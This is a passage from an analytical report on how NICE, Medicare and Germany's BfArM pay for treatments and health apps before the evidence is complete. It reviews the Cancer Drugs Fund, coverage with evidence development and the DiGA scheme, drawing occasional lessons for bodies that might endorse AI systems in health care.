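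In effect, NICE made the exit decision in 2018. FDAnews' *NICE Approves Three MS Drugs After Price Reductions* (2018) reports that draft guidance in May recommended Avonex, Copaxone and Rebif after their makers cut prices, and rejected Bayer's Betaferon as poor value. The following month, NICE (2018) replaced the refusal it had issued 16 years earlier. Patients already taking a drug that NICE did not recommend could stay on it. The companies therefore cut their prices when NICE was about to decide and could still refuse, not because the scheme's formula required it.

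By then the drugs had affected other decisions. Straight Statistics' *NICE and public health science challenged by MS risk sharing scheme* pointed out in 2010 that newer multiple sclerosis drugs were being compared with those in the scheme, which NICE had judged poor value. A new drug that costs slightly more than an overpriced one can look like good value, even if both are poor value compared with no drug. Palace and colleagues confirm that NICE compared newer drugs with the older ones. A conditional endorsement can therefore lower the standard for later products long before anyone makes the exit decision.

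### The first Cancer Drugs Fund

The government set up the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to pay for cancer drugs in England that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. Ministers intended it as a stopgap until they could introduce "value-based pricing", which would have counted more kinds of benefit when setting a drug's price. They shelved that plan when the interested groups could not agree, but kept the fund. The fund's spending rose from £200 million in 2011/12 to over £400 million in 2014/15, according to *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types* (Morrell, Wordsworth and colleagues, 2018).

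Kang and Cairns (2022), in *Don’t Think Twice, It’s All Right*, write that the Cancer Drugs Fund had no clear criteria for accepting or removing drugs, and that its cost became unsustainable without any evidence of benefit to patients. The fund also left little information behind. When the lymphoma drug brentuximab vedotin was later appraised, one open question was how many patients went on to have a stem cell transplant. The fund had paid for the drug for three years, but the answer had to come from a questionnaire sent to consultants.

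In 2017 Aggarwal and colleagues examined the trials behind 47 uses of 29 drugs that patients could get through the fund in January 2015. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* (Dickson, Boland and colleagues, 2018) reports their finding that most of those uses relied on trials that had found little or no survival benefit. A drug can also help by relieving symptoms, so this does not show that the money was wasted. But the fund had collected no evidence that could show whether patients had benefited in other ways.

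The NHS therefore spent hundreds of millions of pounds a year on the Cancer Drugs Fund to overrule or pre-empt its own assessor, and learned very little from it. The multiple sclerosis scheme was slow and badly governed, but it eventually produced an estimate of how well the drugs worked.

### The 2016 reform

Since 2016 NICE has assessed every new cancer drug, and the fund has taken only those that NICE refers to it, an arrangement NICE calls managed access. When a committee finds the evidence for a drug too uncertain for routine use, it can recommend the drug for the fund on three conditions, which Morrell and colleagues describe. The drug must have a "plausible potential" to meet NICE's normal limit on cost per QALY. Data from NHS patients must be able to settle the clinical doubts. The new data, including results from trials already under way, must be able to inform a fresh decision,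 normally within 24 months.

NICE and NHS England then turn the committee's doubts into specific questions and agree with the company how to answer them. The two main sources of evidence are longer follow-up of patients in the company's trials and the Systemic Anti-Cancer Therapy (SACT) dataset, to which NHS hospitals must report the cancer drugs they give. SACT works as a registry, a database meant to record every user of a given kind of treatment. It supplies real-world data, which come from ordinary use outside a controlled trial.

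While a drug is in the fund, the NHS pays a price that NICE considers cost-effective on the evidence so far. At the end of that period, NICE reviews the new evidence and any new price offer, then makes the exit decision. It cannot use the review to change the group of patients or the comparator it set at the start. A similar scheme, the Innovative Medicines Fund, covers other diseases and was planned to let drugs stay in it for up to five years.

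Morrell and colleagues doubted from the start that two years of NHS data would resolve the most important uncertainties. They studied 29 appraisals of cancer drugs from the two years before the reform. The two most common problems were that too few trial patients had died to show how long the drug extended life, and that the trials had not compared the drug with the treatment English patients received. In one case, the company had followed patients for a median of two years and projected their survival over 15 years. Following new NHS patients for two years would add nothing about long-term survival in such a case.

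It wouldn't fix a missing comparison either. Doctors choose a drug according to the patient's condition, so people who get one drug differ from people who get another. A successful new drug can also replace the treatment it should be compared with. Avelumab, for a rare skin cancer, was replacing the previous treatment around the world, so nobody could collect new data on that treatment. Similarly, a hospital that replaced its triage nurses with an AI system before anyone had measured the nurses' error rate would lose the most useful comparison.

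### What happened at the exit decisions

Kang and Cairns reviewed the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed fund, up to August 2022. NICE recommended 21 of them (87.5%) for routine use. It kept its earlier recommendation in 18 of the 24 cases and made small changes to it in three. Of the three drugs that failed, one did so because the company decided not to make a case. The second decision came an average of 35.6 months after the first, almost a year later than planned.

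Most of the evidence that settled doubts came from longer follow-up in the trials. Companies did not use SACT data in nine of the 24 reviews, and the data supplied a number for the main economic model in only five. In most of the others, the data served as a check on the trial results. The dataset did not record cancer progression or quality of life. It also often covered fewer patients than the trial. For avelumab, it covered 52 patients with a median follow-up of six months, compared with 116 patients and 16 months in the trial.

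For the blood cancer drug ibrutinib, by contrast, the committee considered the NHS data more relevant than the trials. The trials had 63 and 31 patients and no control group, while SACT had 823 patients. The company based its survival estimates mainly on the NHS data, and NICE turned the drug down. NICE recommended venetoclax, also relying mainly on SACT data, so good NHS data do not always lead to a refusal. These two cases show that routine data can strongly influence a decision when the trials are weak and the data cover many patients.

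Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa, in *Bridging the Uncertainty*, studied 24 exits between February 2022 and March 2025, a period that partly overlaps with the earlier review. NICE approved 23 of them, five for a narrower group of patients than before. The median time from entry to routine funding had risen to 43.6 months. This is a serious delay for a medicine, but the drug stays the same throughout, whereas a developer of frontier AI would probably have replaced its model several times in that period.

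NICE staff have begun to check whether the fund resolves the uncertainties about its drugs. For *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, which reported preliminary results in 2026, Okediji, Austin and colleagues selected 12 drugs at random and found 30 uncertainties in their data agreements. By the time of the exit decision, NICE's committees considered 37% of these resolved, 17% partly resolved and 47% unresolved. In four cases the drug's measured advantage over its comparator had shrunk slightly. NICE promised results for all the fund's drugs by autumn 2026, which are due to inform an internal review of managed access.

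### Re-running the models with NHS data

A separate group at NICE asked what would have happened if committees had used the SACT data fully. *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access* (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reports on 11 appraisals in which analysts re-ran the economic models with NHS survival and treatment times. NHS patients usually survived for less time than trial patients, and they often stopped treatment sooner.

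SACT supplied figures only for the new drug, so the analysts had to estimate how patients would have done without it. They assumed that the drug's relative effect was the same in the NHS as in the trial. Suppose a drug halves the death rate in a trial, where patients live four years on average with it and two without. If NHS patients taking the drug live only two years, the analysts would assume that they would have lived one year without it. The gain falls from two years to one, so if a course of treatment costs the same in both settings, the cost of each extra year doubles. If NHS patients also stop treatment sooner, the treatment costs less and the cost of each extra year may barely change.

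Cost per QALY was at least 20% higher with NHS data in five of the 11 appraisals, and in one of these it was 199% higher, about three times the original figure. It changed by less than 5% in four appraisals and fell in two. The larger fall was 22%, for tisagenlecleucel, a treatment for leukaemia in children and young adults. The analysts judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals.

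These proportions do not apply to the whole fund, because the analysts mostly picked drugs for which NHS results already seemed to differ from the trials. The method may also overrate some drugs, since it takes the relative effect from the trial and cannot detect when a drug loses its advantage over other treatments in ordinary use.

The group recommended that companies include such calculations in every exit review where possible, or explain why they had not. This improvement would take little extra work, since hospitals already report the data.

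### Good selection or difficulty in saying no

The high approval rate could mean that NICE picks promising drugs at the start and later evidence supports those choices. It could also mean that NICE finds it hard to withdraw a drug that doctors and patients have used for three or four years.

Some evidence suggests that the fund selects drugs well. Companies must show that a drug could plausibly be cost-effective before it enters the fund. Afsardeir and Ruiz de Villa found that companies claimed similar gains in length and quality of life at entry and at exit, though these were the companies' own estimates. Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025), in *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability*, found that among drugs that never entered the fund, NICE was less likely to approve those it had considered for the fund than the rest. This suggests that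 NICE does not admit every doubtful drug.

The approval rate is also not far above NICE's rate before the reform. NICE recommended 23 of the 29 pre-reform cancer drugs that Morrell and colleagues studied, or 79%. At that rate, it would have approved 19 of the first 24 drugs to leave the fund, and it approved 21. A difference of two drugs is weak evidence that exit reviews are unusually lenient.

The approvals do suggest leniency, because they depended little on whether NICE's doubts had been resolved. NICE sent these drugs to the fund because it had specific doubts about them, and according to preliminary figures nearly half of those doubts remained when it reconsidered the drugs. In several cases it also decided without calculations that might have changed its decision. NICE can refuse a much-wanted medicine before the NHS has begun to supply it, as it did with the Alzheimer's antibodies,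 but refusing a drug when it leaves the fund takes away a treatment that patients can already get.

Price complicates both explanations. A company can offer a larger discount at the exit review, and a low enough price can make a drug good value even on pessimistic assumptions. NICE might then reasonably recommend the drug with its clinical questions unanswered. Dickson and colleagues found that 37 of 45 positive NICE decisions on an earlier group of cancer drugs depended on a discount. Discounts are often confidential, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether a decision was based on the evidence or the price.

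Kang and Cairns suggest that the exit review may work as a check that the first decision still fits the evidence, rather than as a company's last chance to make its case. They add that nobody knows what NICE and the companies would have done if the fund had not existed. Reasonable selection probably explains much of the approval rate, and the reviews have probably been too weak to catch many of the mistakes. The three early failures show that NICE can refuse a drug, but they are too few to show that it does so whenever it should.

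### Whether the fund encourages thin evidence

If a company can get its drug into use on early data, it has less reason to wait for better data. *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data* (Kang, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 301 appraisals of cancer drugs from 2011 to 2023. It classed survival data as "highly immature" if fewer than 20% of the patients in the main trial had died. The share of appraisals with such data rose from 16% before the 2016 reform to 43% after it.

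Much of that rise had other causes. More of the later drugs were for early-stage cancers, in which patients live longer, and more of the trials had no control group. After allowing for such differences, Kang and colleagues estimated a rise from 25.1% to 40.4%. A rise that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed, so it is not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also assumed that the data were highly immature in the quarter of cases where they could not find the figures, but leaving those cases out gave similar results.

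They think it unlikely that one country's fund would change the design of many trials, because companies plan trials mainly to satisfy regulators around the world. Permission is the more likely source of the problem. Dickson and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs that the European regulator approved for 68 uses between 2009 and 2013. At approval, trials had shown longer survival for only 24 of those uses. After a median of 5.4 years on the market, the benefit was still uncertain for 33. NICE has to make its recommendation around the time of approval, so it has to rely on whatever evidence the regulator accepted.

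The fund does attract the drugs with the weakest evidence, as intended. After the adjustments, NICE sent 30.4% of drugs with highly immature data to the fund, compared with 11.5% of those with mature data. Some of these drugs would otherwise have received routine funding. The fund guarantees a second decision on each drug, whereas Kang and colleagues note that NICE rarely revisits a drug after recommending it for routine use.

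Its use has also declined since entries peaked between 2017 and 2019, according to Paul and colleagues, who connect this with the NHS's greater willingness to negotiate special price deals. The average number of uncertainties per drug rose slightly, from 1.75 to 2.05, after NICE changed its methods in 2022. More drugs may therefore be reaching routine use through a discount, without the company having to find out how well they work.

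### Pressure on NICE's threshold

The multiple sclerosis scheme and the first Cancer Drugs Fund both gave patients drugs that NICE had turned down. In each case ministers left NICE's judgement unchanged and found another way to pay. In December 2025 the government instead agreed to change the standard NICE applies.

The change was part of an agreement on medicines between the United Kingdom and the United States. The British government agreed to pay more for new medicines and to raise both ends of NICE's normal range by £5,000 per QALY, to their present level. In return, the American government agreed to exempt British medicines from tariffs. Ministers gained their power to direct NICE on the threshold a few months later.

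For a drug that gives each patient half a QALY more than existing care, the highest acceptable extra cost rises from £15,000 to £17,500. At the lower end of the range it rises by a quarter, from £10,000 to £12,500. The new limit also makes the fund's first entry condition easier to meet, and some drugs can go straight into routine use instead of entering the fund. The top of the ordinary range is now only £1,000 below the figure that the government allowed for multiple sclerosis drugs as a special case in 2002.

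One argument for a higher threshold was that NICE had used the old range for many years while prices rose, so it had become stricter in real terms. But in 2010 the statistician Sheila Bird had questioned in Straight Statistics whether a health service under austerity could afford even £15,000 per QALY. A trade negotiation is also a poor way to estimate what other patients lose when the NHS spends money on a new drug.

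Even so, this kind of pressure damages an assessor less than some others would. The new range is public and applies to every company's medicines. NICE's committees still decide how strong the evidence is and how much health a drug provides. A minister who ordered NICE to approve a particular drug, or to accept a weaker trial from a particular company, would interfere with those judgements. A body that endorsed AI systems might have no price threshold, but it would have to set other limits, such as the highest error rate it would accept in triage. A government that wanted a developer's investment would have a reason to press the body to change those limits.

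## Medicare's coverage with evidence development

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, also pays for treatments before the evidence is complete, but on stricter terms than the NHS. In England, a patient gets a drug through the Cancer Drugs Fund and the hospital reports the outcome. Under Medicare's scheme, called coverage with evidence development, Medicare pays for a treatment only if the patient is in an approved trial or registry, so no patient is covered until someone sets one up.

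### The question the FDA leaves open

The FDA decides whether a product is safe and effective. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, decides whether it is "reasonable and necessary" for the people Medicare insures. Medicare generally requires a device to have FDA approval or clearance, but neither guarantees coverage, according to *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

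The two agencies can reach different answers because the trials that win FDA approval often include few of Medicare's typical patients. *Coverage With Evidence Development* (2022), a review of the scheme in the *American Journal of Managed Care*, singles out older people and those with several illnesses as underrepresented. Suppose a device prevents strokes in otherwise healthy 65-year-olds. An 82-year-old with diabetes and kidney disease is more likely to have complications and has fewer years to benefit. The FDA can properly approve the device without knowing whether it would help such a patient.

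CMS's decision is therefore an endorsement in the sense used here, although it differs from NICE's. CMS officials told GAO that they decide on payment only after deciding on coverage, so cost per QALY does not play the role it does at NICE.

Most coverage decisions are regional. Sixteen contractors process Medicare's claims and set rules for their own areas, while CMS issued an average of about eight national decisions a year in the decade before the 2022 review. CMS sets an evidence condition as part of a national decision. Its staff review the research and publish a proposal, including criteria for any studies they want. The public has 30 days to comment, and CMS then publishes the final decision. CMS later approves individual trials or registries that meet the criteria and may review their findings afterward.

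CMS has nine months to complete the analysis, or 12 if it commissions an outside review, and it met the deadline in 44 of the 53 cases that GAO examined. GAO lists no deadline for approving a study, reviewing its results or lifting the condition. Medicare's scheme therefore has a condition and the possibility of a new decision, but it lacks the time limit that is part of a conditional endorsement as defined earlier.

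### The emphysema trial

The clearest success began before CMS set up the formal programme. Lung volume reduction surgery removes some of the most damaged lung tissue in people with severe emphysema so that the rest can work better. In 1996 Medicare decided to pay for the operation only within a randomised trial, the National Emphysema Treatment Trial. The trial compared surgery plus medical treatment with medical treatment alone, so it had the control group that the British multiple sclerosis scheme lacked.

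Surgery raised the risk of death in a group of patients with very poor lung function, and the researchers stopped enrolling such patients partway through the trial. But patients who had disease mainly in the upper part of the lungs and could manage little exercise were more likely to survive with the operation than without it. Medicare later agreed to pay for surgery outside the trial for the kinds of patients who had benefited.

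Surgeons could not have learned this by following only the people they operated on. Many people with advanced emphysema die whether or not they have surgery, so a death after the operation does not show that the operation caused it. An average across all patients would also have hidden the harm to one group and the gain to another.

The trial's funding was as important as its design. No company owns a surgical operation, so none had a strong reason to pay for the research. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, sponsored the trial jointly with Medicare.

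### Twenty-seven programmes

CMS formally began coverage with evidence development in 2005. The 2022 review counted 27 programmes, which had lasted between 1 and 16 years. Eight concerned heart and vascular disease. About three-quarters extended an existing treatment or test to new patients, and the others covered something new.

Most of them produced some research. In 23 programmes the reviewers found at least one approved trial or registry, and 20 of those had published results of some kind. The other four had no study at all:

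- electrical nerve stimulation for chronic low back pain
- home oxygen for cluster headache
- air-pressure machines for sleep apnoea
- antibodies for Alzheimer's disease.

CMS had only just restricted coverage of the Alzheimer's antibodies when the review appeared, so it was too early to expect studies of them. Timing does not explain the lack of studies of the other three.

CMS had lifted the evidence requirements in only four programmes, after four to 12 years. These covered stents for the arteries in the neck, implantable defibrillators, MRI scans for people with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for chronic wounds. It had revoked two other national coverage decisions, one on artificial hearts after 13 years and one on home oxygen after ten.

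When CMS revoked two of its decisions, it left its regional contractors to decide whether to cover the treatments, so none of the six exits was a national refusal. NICE, by contrast, turned down three of the first 24 drugs to leave the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund. This is weak evidence that CMS was lenient, because the other 21 programmes had not reached an exit decision.

The reviewers found no feature that reliably distinguished programmes that ended with full coverage from those that CMS revoked. The artificial heart programme had six trials, published results and specific questions to answer, much like the programmes that gained full coverage. CMS revoked the artificial heart coverage decision after the manufacturer asked it to reconsider, on the grounds that a national rule was "no longer necessary or appropriate".

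This uncertainty can discourage research. A company that pays for a trial or registry may not know how long it will have to continue, what result would count as success, or whether it would lose Medicare coverage and perhaps FDA approval if the result were poor. The reviewers recommend that CMS set a timetable, milestones and a standard for success when it first imposes the condition. Their proposal would still allow different study designs, but it would stop a programme from continuing for years without anyone having to account for the delay.

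### Defibrillators and home oxygen

An implantable defibrillator detects a dangerous heart rhythm and corrects it with a shock. In 2005 Medicare began paying for the device in a large new group of patients, who were at risk of sudden cardiac death but had not had a cardiac arrest. Hospitals had to enter these patients in a registry.

Several groups wanted the registry to work. A few manufacturers stood to gain a large market, heart specialists cared about preventing sudden deaths, and CMS had set out specific questions. The registry collected data for more than 12 years, but it never became part of hospitals' ordinary routine, and participating hospitals and doctors had to do the extra work. When CMS stopped requiring the registry in 2018, hospitals therefore had a strong reason to leave it.

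That may be acceptable if the questions behind a registry have been answered and the product has stopped changing. It would be a more serious problem for frontier AI, because a developer might replace a model soon after the exit decision, when the hospitals using it no longer had to record anything.

Cluster headache causes repeated attacks of severe pain on one side of the head, and some patients breathe oxygen to relieve them. In 2011 CMS agreed to cover home oxygen for these patients if they took part in a study. Nobody set up a study in the next ten years, so the programme collected no data.

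The reviewers give several reasons. Many companies sell oxygen, and none could expect to earn much from proving that it works for a fairly small group. Specialists were also not uncertain enough about its benefit to justify assigning some patients to go without it. CMS had not set a specific question that might have brought researchers together. When it revoked the decision in 2021, CMS called the study requirements "well intentioned" but difficult to apply to these patients in this setting.

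The demand for evidence therefore had the same effect as a refusal, but CMS never had to defend it as one. Both the FDA and CMS had judged that the treatment might help, yet the reviewers describe treatments in this position as essentially unavailable to Medicare patients. The emphysema operation also lacked a manufacturer, but public money paid for its trial.

The reviewers want CMS to settle who will fund, run and maintain a study before it makes coverage depend on one. An AI endorsement body would need the same rule, especially for open models. A large developer might pay for a trial of its own triage system, but a model that any hospital can download and adapt may have no company that would gain enough to fund one, even if it is the better system.

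### Whether CMS used the evidence it demanded

Such a condition is easiest to justify if the results shape the next decision. Mooghali, Moneer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Evidence Informing Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Decision Updates*, checked which publications CMS cited when it updated its decisions. Of the 26 treatments and services they counted between 2005 and 2023, only ten had an updated decision. The median wait was 7.9 years.

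| Publications cited in the ten updated decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Studies done under the evidence condition | 56 | 24% |
| Other studies | 114 | 49% |
| Reviews, guidelines and similar documents | 62 | 27% |

CMS cited about two outside studies for each one it had required. In every updated decision, it cited at least one outside study to answer the questions it had set at the start.

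Citation counts are a crude measure, since one good trial can matter more than 20 weak studies. The required studies were also slightly more likely to be randomised (13 of 56, compared with 21 of the 114 others). But 37 of the required studies used existing patient records, a much weaker design than that of the emphysema trial.

The outside studies also often left it unclear whether a treatment works for Medicare's patients. CMS demands more evidence largely because these patients are older and sicker than those in earlier trials, but only three of the 114 outside studies enrolled Medicare patients alone, and 69 enrolled people from other countries. Still, the outside research suggests that an assessor should check what studies are already under way before it makes patients' access depend on a new one.

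### Heart valves, 2012 to 2026

The longest-running dispute over the scheme concerns aortic stenosis, in which the valve between the heart's main pumping chamber and the rest of the body stiffens and narrows. CMS estimates that more than 12% of its beneficiaries aged 65 and over have the disease and more than 3% have a severe case (Money Talks News, *Medicare Just Reversed a 14-Year Rule That Made Heart Patients Wait*, 2026). Surgeons once had to open the chest to replace the valve. In transcatheter aortic valve replacement (TAVR), a doctor instead passes a folded valve through a blood vessel and opens it inside the heart.

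CMS first agreed to cover TAVR in May 2012, when the procedure was an option for older patients for whom open surgery was too risky (American College of Cardiology, *STS and ACC Support National Coverage Determination for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, 2012). CMS required evidence collection and approved a national registry, which the College runs with the Society of Thoracic Surgeons. CMS also approved several trials, including one by the manufacturer Edwards Lifesciences in patients with severe disease but no symptoms (CMS, *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*).

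By 2019 doctors had treated tens of thousands of patients with TAVR. The Alliance for Aging Research, an advocacy group, urged CMS to declare the evidence programme a success and cover TAVR outright. When CMS revised the policy that June, it kept the registry condition, as well as rules on the experience of hospitals and doctors and on joint decisions by surgeons and cardiologists.

The next revision began in July 2025, when Edwards asked CMS to cover patients without symptoms, for whom the FDA had approved the company's Sapien 3 valve in April. Edwards also wanted CMS to drop the evidence condition. An analyst told MedTech Dive that about a third of people with severe aortic stenosis have no symptoms. By CMS's figures, that would be about one in 100 older beneficiaries.

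The request relied on Edwards's EARLY TAVR trial, which compared immediate valve replacement to regular monitoring in 901 patients. Patients who had immediate replacement did better on the trial's main measure, which combined deaths, strokes and unplanned hospital admissions for heart problems. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Comments on The National Coverage Analysis for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement* (2026) opposed coverage and objected to this measure. A treatment can do well on it by keeping people out of hospital, even if they live no longer.

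Diana Zuckerman, the Center's president, raised two further objections in *Edwards’ request for broader TAVR Medicare coverage gets pushback*. Most people in the trial were at low risk from surgery, so the results might not apply to most Medicare patients. A valve implanted earlier also has more years to wear out, and the patient may need another procedure. These are good reasons to want more evidence, but untreated disease is dangerous too. CMS cited a large American study in which about 45% of patients with untreated severe stenosis died within four years.

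CMS published its proposal in June 2026 and finalised the policy on 10 September, according to Money Talks News. The policy ended the evidence condition for patients with symptoms and extended coverage to patients without symptoms, but only while evidence collection continues for the latter group, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026). CMS therefore took 14 years to end the condition for patients with symptoms, and at the same time began a new conditional endorsement for those without. It plans to propose a decision by March 2027 on a different disease, in which the valve leaks.

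Splitting the decision made sense because evidence about people who are breathless or faint does not settle whether to operate on people who feel well. A single yes or no for both groups would have been wrong for one of them.

### What the valve registry can and cannot show

The registry has been especially useful for questions about how hospitals should provide TAVR. ACC, SCAI and STS (2026), three American societies of heart specialists and surgeons, cite an analysis of more than 350,000 procedures from 2020 to 2023. Doctors who performed fewer than 15 a year had slightly worse results than those who performed more than 37, with roughly four to seven extra bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, depending on the outcome. A small trial would have had little chance of detecting such a difference. About a third of TAVR doctors fell below 15, the annual minimum that CMS had proposed.

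The registry is much less suited to showing whether a patient should have the procedure, because it records only people who have had it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients without symptoms died within a year of getting a valve. The same 50 deaths would mean that the procedure saved lives if 80 of 1,000 similar patients would have died under monitoring, but that it did harm if only 30 would have.

CMS tried to address this in its June proposal by asking for a comparison group of patients receiving other care over the same period. The three societies replied that the registry alone might not be enough for such a comparison, which could require insurance claims or other outside data. They also asked CMS to treat participation in a national, audited registry as enough to meet the evidence condition. That would make compliance easier, but it could remove the comparison that would make the evidence most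 useful.

The societies also wanted the registry to remain mandatory. The American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026) noted that CMS had not explicitly required participation. The societies warned that a hospital could avoid some of the data collection by concentrating on patients outside the evidence condition. This is a real weakness, but two of the three societies run the registry and have an interest in its future.

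Valve durability is another problem. In January 2026 the Society of Thoracic Surgeons (2026) argued that the evidence condition should continue until doctors knew enough about managing the disease over a patient's lifetime, including how long valves last and how often patients need another. By July it had joined the other two societies in accepting that the original condition had achieved its purpose. They still wanted evidence on several narrower groups, such as people born with a two-part aortic valve, whom the main trials had excluded. But their proposed registry rules required only that patients be followed for at least one year. To show whether a valve lasts ten years, the registry would have to follow patients for much longer or draw on other records.

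### Patients who cannot join a study

Under this scheme, Medicare refuses to pay for an FDA-approved treatment if the patient lives too far from a participating hospital or doesn't meet a study's entry rules. The Alliance for Aging Research criticised the scheme on these grounds in its *Alliance Report* (2023), arguing that the conditions direct care to urban medical centres in wealthier areas, which makes rural patients and communities of colour more likely to go without. The Alliance adds that CMS has sometimes used unequal participation in studies as a reason to prolong the restriction.

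Sue Peschin, the Alliance's president, called the scheme a tool for rationing care and said, "CMS is not a science agency; it is a payer." CMS does save money when it limits coverage, so it has a financial interest in keeping a condition in place.

The critics have interests too. Edwards, which sells the valves, told CMS in January 2026 that TAVR had met its evidence requirements. In the same month, the Alliance, a nonprofit organisation whose announcement of the report does not name its funders, asked CMS to remove the condition and cover every FDA-approved use in aortic stenosis, which was close to what Edwards wanted. The Heart Valve Disease Policy Task Force (2026), a group of 30 clinicians and patient advocates, also supported ending the condition for patients with symptoms, and argued that the old rules had held back programmes in underserved areas. The access argument may still be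 right despite this shared position, but the Alliance's announcement gives no figures for how many patients Medicare turned away.

How much access patients lose depends heavily on the type of study. A registry can include everyone treated at a participating hospital, and the 350,000 valve procedures show that a treatment can become common even when coverage requires a registry. Rules on staffing and minimum numbers of procedures may exclude more hospitals than the registry paperwork does. A randomised trial restricts access much more, because it takes place at fewer hospitals and some volunteers do not get the treatment.

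Defenders of the scheme reply that, without it, Medicare often would not fully cover the treatment. The 2022 review describes the programme as a way to make promising treatments available when the evidence falls short of Medicare's normal standard. Its example is the Watchman, an implant meant to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. The main trial at first failed to show that the device was equivalent to blood-thinning drugs. The FDA approved it after further studies, and the reviewers think it might not have survived without conditional coverage. Whether that counts in the scheme's favour depends on how well the device works.

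The three heart societies also argue that, without a national rule for new uses of TAVR, regional contractors could adopt different policies and a patient's access would depend on where they lived. Removing a national evidence condition can therefore reduce access in some places and increase it in others.

The emphysema trial supports a stronger reply, which is that losing access to an unproven treatment is a definite loss only if the treatment works. Medicare's restriction kept many people from having the operation, including some whom it would have helped, but the restriction also protected people whom the operation would have killed. Nobody could reliably tell the two groups apart beforehand. This reply does not excuse the home oxygen programme, in which patients went without the treatment and researchers learned nothing.

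### The dispute over legal authority

The Alliance also argues that Congress never authorised CMS to make coverage depend on joining a study. In its view, CMS misused its power to make national coverage decisions when it created the scheme in 2005.

CMS cited the Social Security Act as the legal basis for its proposed TAVR policy, according to a marked-up copy of the proposal that JenaValve Technology (2026), a manufacturer seeking coverage for its own valve, sent to the agency. For patients with symptoms, CMS relied on section 1862(a)(1)(A), which contains the ordinary "reasonable and necessary" test. For patients without symptoms, it relied on section 1862(a)(1)(E), which concerns research.

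CMS can therefore point to a legal basis for the scheme, but only by reading a research provision broadly enough to support a national coverage programme. The Alliance itself expected CMS to encourage Congress to write the power into law. A clear statute would give the scheme a firmer legal basis, and Congress could use it to set the deadlines for exit decisions that CMS has not set.

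## Germany's prescription health apps

Unlike Medicare's scheme, German law sets a deadline for proving that a health app works. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists in Germany have been able to prescribe health apps, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. An app can join the list of covered apps before its maker has proved that it works, but the maker then has 12 months, or 24 at most, to supply the proof. If the maker doesn't, the app is supposed to come off the list.

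The German name for these apps is *digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (DiGA). Most are courses that patients work through on their own, often over 90 days, with exercises for problems such as depression, insomnia or back pain. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) runs the list of DiGA and says that about 73 million insured people are entitled to use it. The scheme is the closest precedent in health care for endorsing AI, because the product is software and its maker can change it at any time.

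### From certification to a listing

A maker first needs a CE mark, which allows it to sell the app as a medical device in the EU. For the lowest risk class, the maker itself can declare that the app meets the requirements, while an outside body checks riskier devices. The CE mark gives permission to sell the app but does not oblige insurers to pay for it.

The maker then applies to BfArM, which usually decides within three months and can take up to three more in justified cases, according to Bremen's *Apply for inclusion of a digital health application*. BfArM checks safety, data protection and technical quality, and looks for evidence of a "positive care effect". *Healthcare effects and evidence robustness of reimbursable digital health applications in Germany* (Sippli, Deckert and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can be a medical benefit, meaning better health, better quality of life,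 a shorter illness or longer survival. It can also be an improvement in how patients receive or manage care, such as sticking to a treatment or understanding their illness. The maker must compare patients who used the app with others who did not, but a retrospective study can be enough.

If the evidence is sufficient, BfArM lists the app permanently. If the evidence is only preliminary, the maker can ask for a provisional listing, which is a conditional endorsement because insurers pay for the app while the maker finishes its study.

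Makers of higher-risk apps do not have this option. Germany opened the scheme to class IIb devices in 2024, but their makers must prove a positive care effect before listing. Setting a higher standard for riskier products is a simple form of evidence tiering, which NICE has developed further for digital products.

### How many apps passed

By the end of 2025 BfArM had listed 74 apps, and 60 of them (81%) had entered provisionally, according to the yearly report on the scheme by the insurers' national association (GKV-Spitzenverband, 2026).

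| Status at the end of 2025 | Apps | Share of all 74 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent from the start | 14 | 19% |
| Provisional, later confirmed | 34 | 46% |
| Provisional, still in the trial period | 10 | 14% |
| Provisional, later removed | 16 | 22% |

BfArM had confirmed 68% of the 50 provisional apps that had reached an exit decision, though a fifth of the confirmed apps had to narrow their scope. It had removed the other 32%, a much larger share than NICE turned down when drugs left the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund. An app is easier to withdraw than a cancer drug, since 83% of app users do not go on to a second course. But the German rule also makes removal the default when proof is missing, so BfArM does not have to make a case against a product that people already use.

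Not every removal followed a failed study. BfArM's directory showed 11 removals in June 2025. Sippli and colleagues report that six were for lack of proof, one was because the maker could not complete its study, and four were at the maker's request. Many applicants never get a listing. By April 2025 there had been 159 initial applications and there were 65 listed apps, according to BfArM slides from DGRA (2025), the German society for regulatory affairs, though some applications may still have been pending.

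The deadline is loose in practice. Only four of the 34 confirmed apps completed the trial period within 12 months, and half took 24 months or longer.

By the end of 2025, doctors and insurers had issued 1.9 million prescriptions and approvals. Patients had activated 1.6 million of these, which cost insurers €401 million. Use is growing quickly, with 695,000 activations and €171 million of spending in 2025. One obesity app, Oviva Direkt, accounted for 44% of that year's activations.

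### Free prices, then repayment

The maker sets the price for the first 12 months. From the 13th month, a price negotiated with the insurers' association applies. If the maker and the association cannot agree, an arbitration board decides.

However, the association cannot negotiate until the trial period ends. If the trial lasts 21 months, insurers keep paying the maker's price for the nine months after the first year, and the maker must later refund the difference between that price and the negotiated one. The maker owes no refund for the first year, even if the app fails.

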